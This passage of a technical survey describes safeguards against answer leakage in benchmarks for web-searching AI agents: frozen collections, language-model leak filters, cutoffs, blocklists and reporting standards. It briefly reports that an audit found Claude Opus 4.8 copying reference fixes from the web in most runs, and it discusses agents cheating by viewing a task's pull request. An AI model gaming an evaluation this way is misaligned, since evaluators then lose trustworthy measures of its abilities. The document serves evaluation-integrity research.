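*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions from BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Live search services change over time and their inner workings are hidden, so a score obtained with one doesn't show how much depends on the model and how much on the search engine. With a fixed collection, the researchers could change either the model or the search method and keep the other the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard keyword search. With a method that searches by meaning, it answered 70.1% correctly and made fewer searches. The open-source Search-R1 answered only 3.86% correctly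 with BM25.

According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the collection mixes human-checked supporting documents with "hard negatives", pages that look relevant but lack the needed evidence. The makers included the answers on purpose, because the test is whether a system can find them. A snapshot for testing problem solving would have to leave the answers out.

Snapshots cover less than the live web. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses about 87 million English pages from a 2022 crawl and keeps only the research questions whose supporting documents are among those pages. In programming, the same rule would drop any question about a library released after 2022, and models need search most for those questions.

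*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) combines a snapshot with a separate cutoff for each question. Models forecast the outcomes of betting markets using 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The database checks every document's creation time before returning it, whether the model searches for the document or opens it directly. This is more reliable than a date filter on the live web, because the archive captured each post when it appeared and later edits don't change the archived copy. A Stack Exchange data dump can't offer the same guarantee, because its posts include later edits.

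The archive covers only 20 Reddit communities, so the researchers kept only the questions for which a language model found strong evidence there. The model was given the outcome and gave credit for evidence supporting it. The selection therefore probably favours questions on which the archive points to the right answer, and makes retrieval look more useful than it would be on a random set of questions.

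Even with this advantage, retrieval sometimes made forecasts worse. It improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, but on entertainment questions it changed more forecasts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Most of those questions asked whether a song would reach number one, and the models treated fans' excitement as evidence. A programming snapshot made up mainly of forum threads could cause similar errors, because users often guess confidently at the cause of a bug.

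### Language models that filter live results

Chai and colleagues object that a small frozen collection no longer resembles the web that agents use in practice. Their Agentic Time Machine keeps live search, but a language model checks every search result and page before it reaches the forecasting system. This model is given the question, the cutoff and the correct answer, and it withholds anything that reveals the answer or is dated after the cutoff.

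On 61 past forecasting questions, the filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points. That drop reflects the removal of both leaked answers and useful material. The models still scored 13 to 25 points higher with filtered web access than without tools, so a good deal of useful material probably got through, perhaps along with some leaks.

The table compares this filter with the one Murphy used. Chai and colleagues checked the filter's decisions on samples of 150 search outputs and 150 page visits against labels assigned without knowledge of those decisions. Murphy's reference labels came from a second language model.

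| What the filter checked | Leaks caught | Clean items withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Time Machine, search outputs | 24 of 26 (92%) | 4 of 124 (3%) |
| Agentic Time Machine, page visits | 41 of 41 (100%) | 14 of 109 (13%) |
| Murphy, search results | 320 of 341 (94%) | 577 of 1,931 (30%) |

Page visits had no missed leaks, but the sample contained only 41 leaks, so the true miss rate could be as high as 8.6%. One of the two missed search leaks had a publication date of April 2019, but its snippet named the top film for a weekend in March 2026, which was all the agent needed to answer the question.

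Chai and colleagues would rather a filter withhold too much than too little. They argue that an agent stops reasoning once it sees a leaked answer, but can usually replace a lost legitimate page with another source. This preference is reasonable for news, which many outlets repeat, but riskier for programming, where a single release note may be the only page that documents a change. If a filter withholds 30% of clean results, as Murphy's did, the evaluator should measure how this affects the score.

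Murphy used a language-model filter as one of four layers. The others were Brave's date filter, date limits on the tools that fetch data, and a block on web addresses that might show the outcome. Brave's filter runs first so that the language model has far fewer pages to read and reject. The same order would save money in a programming test.

Chai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between filtered scores on past questions and scores on live questions that nobody could yet answer. This is encouraging, but the 11 runs came from only five methods, four of which use GPT-5.4. A high correlation also doesn't rule out leaks, since leaks that raised every method's score by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation.

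### New and private tasks

LiveCodeBench established the practice of continually adding new programming tasks. It collects contest problems and records each one's release date, so an evaluator can score a model using only problems newer than the model's training data. SWE-rebench has since done the same with GitHub issues.

New tasks reduce the amount of legitimate material that a cutoff removes, although they don't prevent leaks through search. If an evaluator tests a system a month after the fix, the date filter removes about a month of such material instead of several years. Scrapers have also had less time to copy the answer. But the evaluator has to keep collecting tasks, and scores from different months may not be comparable because the tasks differ.

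Keeping tasks private can hide the answers, but only if the source material is private too. DoGBench keeps the scoring criteria and reference answers for 117 of its 292 items private, but the underlying pull requests are still public, so Liu and colleagues also need the sealed harness. A company can avoid this problem by building tasks from its own unpublished code, as Cursor does, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair. Private tasks also need careful handling during the test, because a system with live search may put parts of a question into its queries.

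### Open access or sealed runs

Some evaluators want systems to have ordinary web access, with people checking the logs afterwards. BeyondSWE (Chen et al.) notes that coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code increasingly offer web search. A test without web access therefore leaves out part of how these tools work in practice.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) studies whether instruction files help coding agents. The researchers let the agents use the web and checked manually for cheating, such as viewing the pull request for the task. They found none, and web access made up less than 1% of the agents' tool calls.

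The low share of calls is weak evidence that open access is safe. An agent that makes 150 tool calls per task could open the reference fix once in every task and still use the web for less than 1% of its calls. The manual check is better evidence, but only for the agents in that study. Cursor's audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had copied fixes from the web in most of its runs, so an evaluator can't assume the next model will behave like the agents in the study.

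Liu and colleagues block internet access for documentation agents because a connected agent can retrieve the merged documentation instead of working from the evidence in the task, though they agree that access can help in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues also favour isolation. They recommend that all agents search the same closed collection, so that the agents differ only in their model or way of reasoning. For commercial agents that use live search, they want providers to disclose the queries, retrieved addresses and intermediate evidence.

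Both positions are reasonable, but they support different claims. An audited open run shows how a coding assistant performs with its normal tools and how often it finds the fix. A claim about unsolved bugs needs a run in which the fix is unavailable, because an open run doesn't show what the assistant would have done without it.

### Choosing safeguards by purpose

The table gives a starting point for three common purposes. The first is to find out what a system could do before a solution existed.

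| Purpose | What the system may read | Cutoff | Main safeguards | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving old public bugs | The code, its earlier history and stored manuals for the right version | Day before the fix became public, for each task | No live web; no later commits; no later package releases | The model may remember the fix |
| Using current documentation | The live web, including recent manuals and release notes | None | A block on the project's fix and known copies; a leak judge on every page; recent tasks | The judge makes mistakes, and the web changes between runs |
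| Searching for information | A frozen collection that contains the answers | The date of the collection | No copies of the benchmark in the collection | Results may not carry over to live search |

For the second purpose, a leak judge makes errors but is still better than a date filter. In the third row, an evaluator who wants to measure how well a commercial search agent works today can replace the frozen collection with live search. The blocklist then has to cover the benchmark's answer key and its copies, and the result will be harder to repeat.

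### A combined design for a Stack Overflow benchmark

In the invented benchmark of 600 Stack Overflow questions, an audit of the date filter found leaked answers for five of 40 sampled questions, and the filter let through eight of ten old threads with later answers. The evaluator wants to test whether a system can solve each problem with what a programmer could have read before anyone posted the solution. A fully sealed run would remove the old forum threads that such a programmer would have used, so the evaluator keeps search and sets the cutoff to the day before each question.

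1. The harness blocks the live Stack Overflow site and serves its threads from a local store. The store dates every answer and edit separately, and returns only text that existed at the cutoff. This fixes the problem with old threads.
2. A blocklist covers known scrapers, copies of the benchmark and papers that print its questions. It applies to search snippets as well as page visits.
3. The search service's date filter removes pages with later dates. The harness then replaces each remaining page with a stored copy from before the cutoff, if one exists. It withholds undated pages, except those from documentation sites that the evaluator listed before the test.
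4. A leak judge reads the live pages for which there is no stored copy. It withholds a page that contains later information or solves the same problem.
5. Each question runs in a fresh container, with no saved searches or notes from other questions. The harness records everything it delivers or withholds, with the reason.

The judge doesn't need to read the stored copies. Their text existed before the question, so even a page that solves the problem is fair evidence. Skipping them also reduces the number of useful pages the judge can wrongly withhold. Suppose the searches return 1,000 clean pages, 600 of which have stored copies. A judge that withholds 30% of the clean pages it reads would remove 300 if it read them all, but 120 if it read only the 400 without stored copies.

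The layers don't fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates can underestimate how many pages get past all of them. Suppose the blocklist misses 40% of the pages with answers and the date filter misses 25%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 10% getting past both. But the pages missing from the blocklist are often obscure mirrors, which are also more likely to have a false date. If half of those pages pass the date filter, 20% get through, twice the estimate. The evaluator therefore has to audit the layers in combination.

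In the new audit, the evaluator checks 170 randomly chosen questions and finds leaked answers for two, a rate of 1.2% (95% interval 0.1% to 4.2%). Even if every leak turned a failure into a success, a 4.2% leak rate would raise the score by only 4.2 points. The evaluator also repeats the test with the 30 known answer pages, because a random sample may contain few of the hardest cases.

The final step is to run all 600 questions three times, once without search, once with the combined safeguards and once with open search. The questions must stay the same because Murphy found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in forecasting performance, which could easily hide a safeguard's effect. If the run with safeguards scores no higher than the run without search, the safeguards may have removed too much, or the system may not need search for these questions. The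 evaluator should also report a separate score for questions newer than the model's training data, since none of these safeguards removes a memorised answer.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a safeguard without knowing how the evaluator applied it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* checked nine benchmark setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, for leaks through three routes: training data, retrieval and the harness. The researchers confirmed leaks in only four setups, all through the harness. But they couldn't rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations of setup and route, partly because they treated missing logs as unknown instead of as evidence that the system was isolated.

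The records also have to come from the system that produced the score. The leaderboard's repair record showed 29 visits to mirrors of GAIA, a test for general assistants, but a different agent had made them. The researchers therefore couldn't say whether the agent they were auditing had also visited mirrors.

A published evaluation should include:

- the purpose of the test and the definition of a leak;
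- the cutoff for each item, the search service, the date of the searches and the rule for undated pages, including any exempt sites;
- the full list of blocked sites, and whether the block covered snippets, page visits and commands;
- for bug-fixing tests, how the evaluator removed later commits and which package releases the system could install;
- the residual leak rate per question and per page, with uncertainty intervals and the method of judging leaks;
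- the share of clean pages that the safeguards withheld, and how the evaluator estimated it;
- scores on the same questions with and without the date filter, and without search, with the number of runs for each;
- the run logs, including queries, addresses, page dates and the reason for each withheld page.

Publishing full logs can leak the answers to systems that later search the web. The evaluator can instead publish the queries, web addresses, dates and leak verdicts, with any answers removed. The complete page text can go only to registered researchers who agree not to redistribute it. Wang and colleagues recommend similar controls for the benchmark files.
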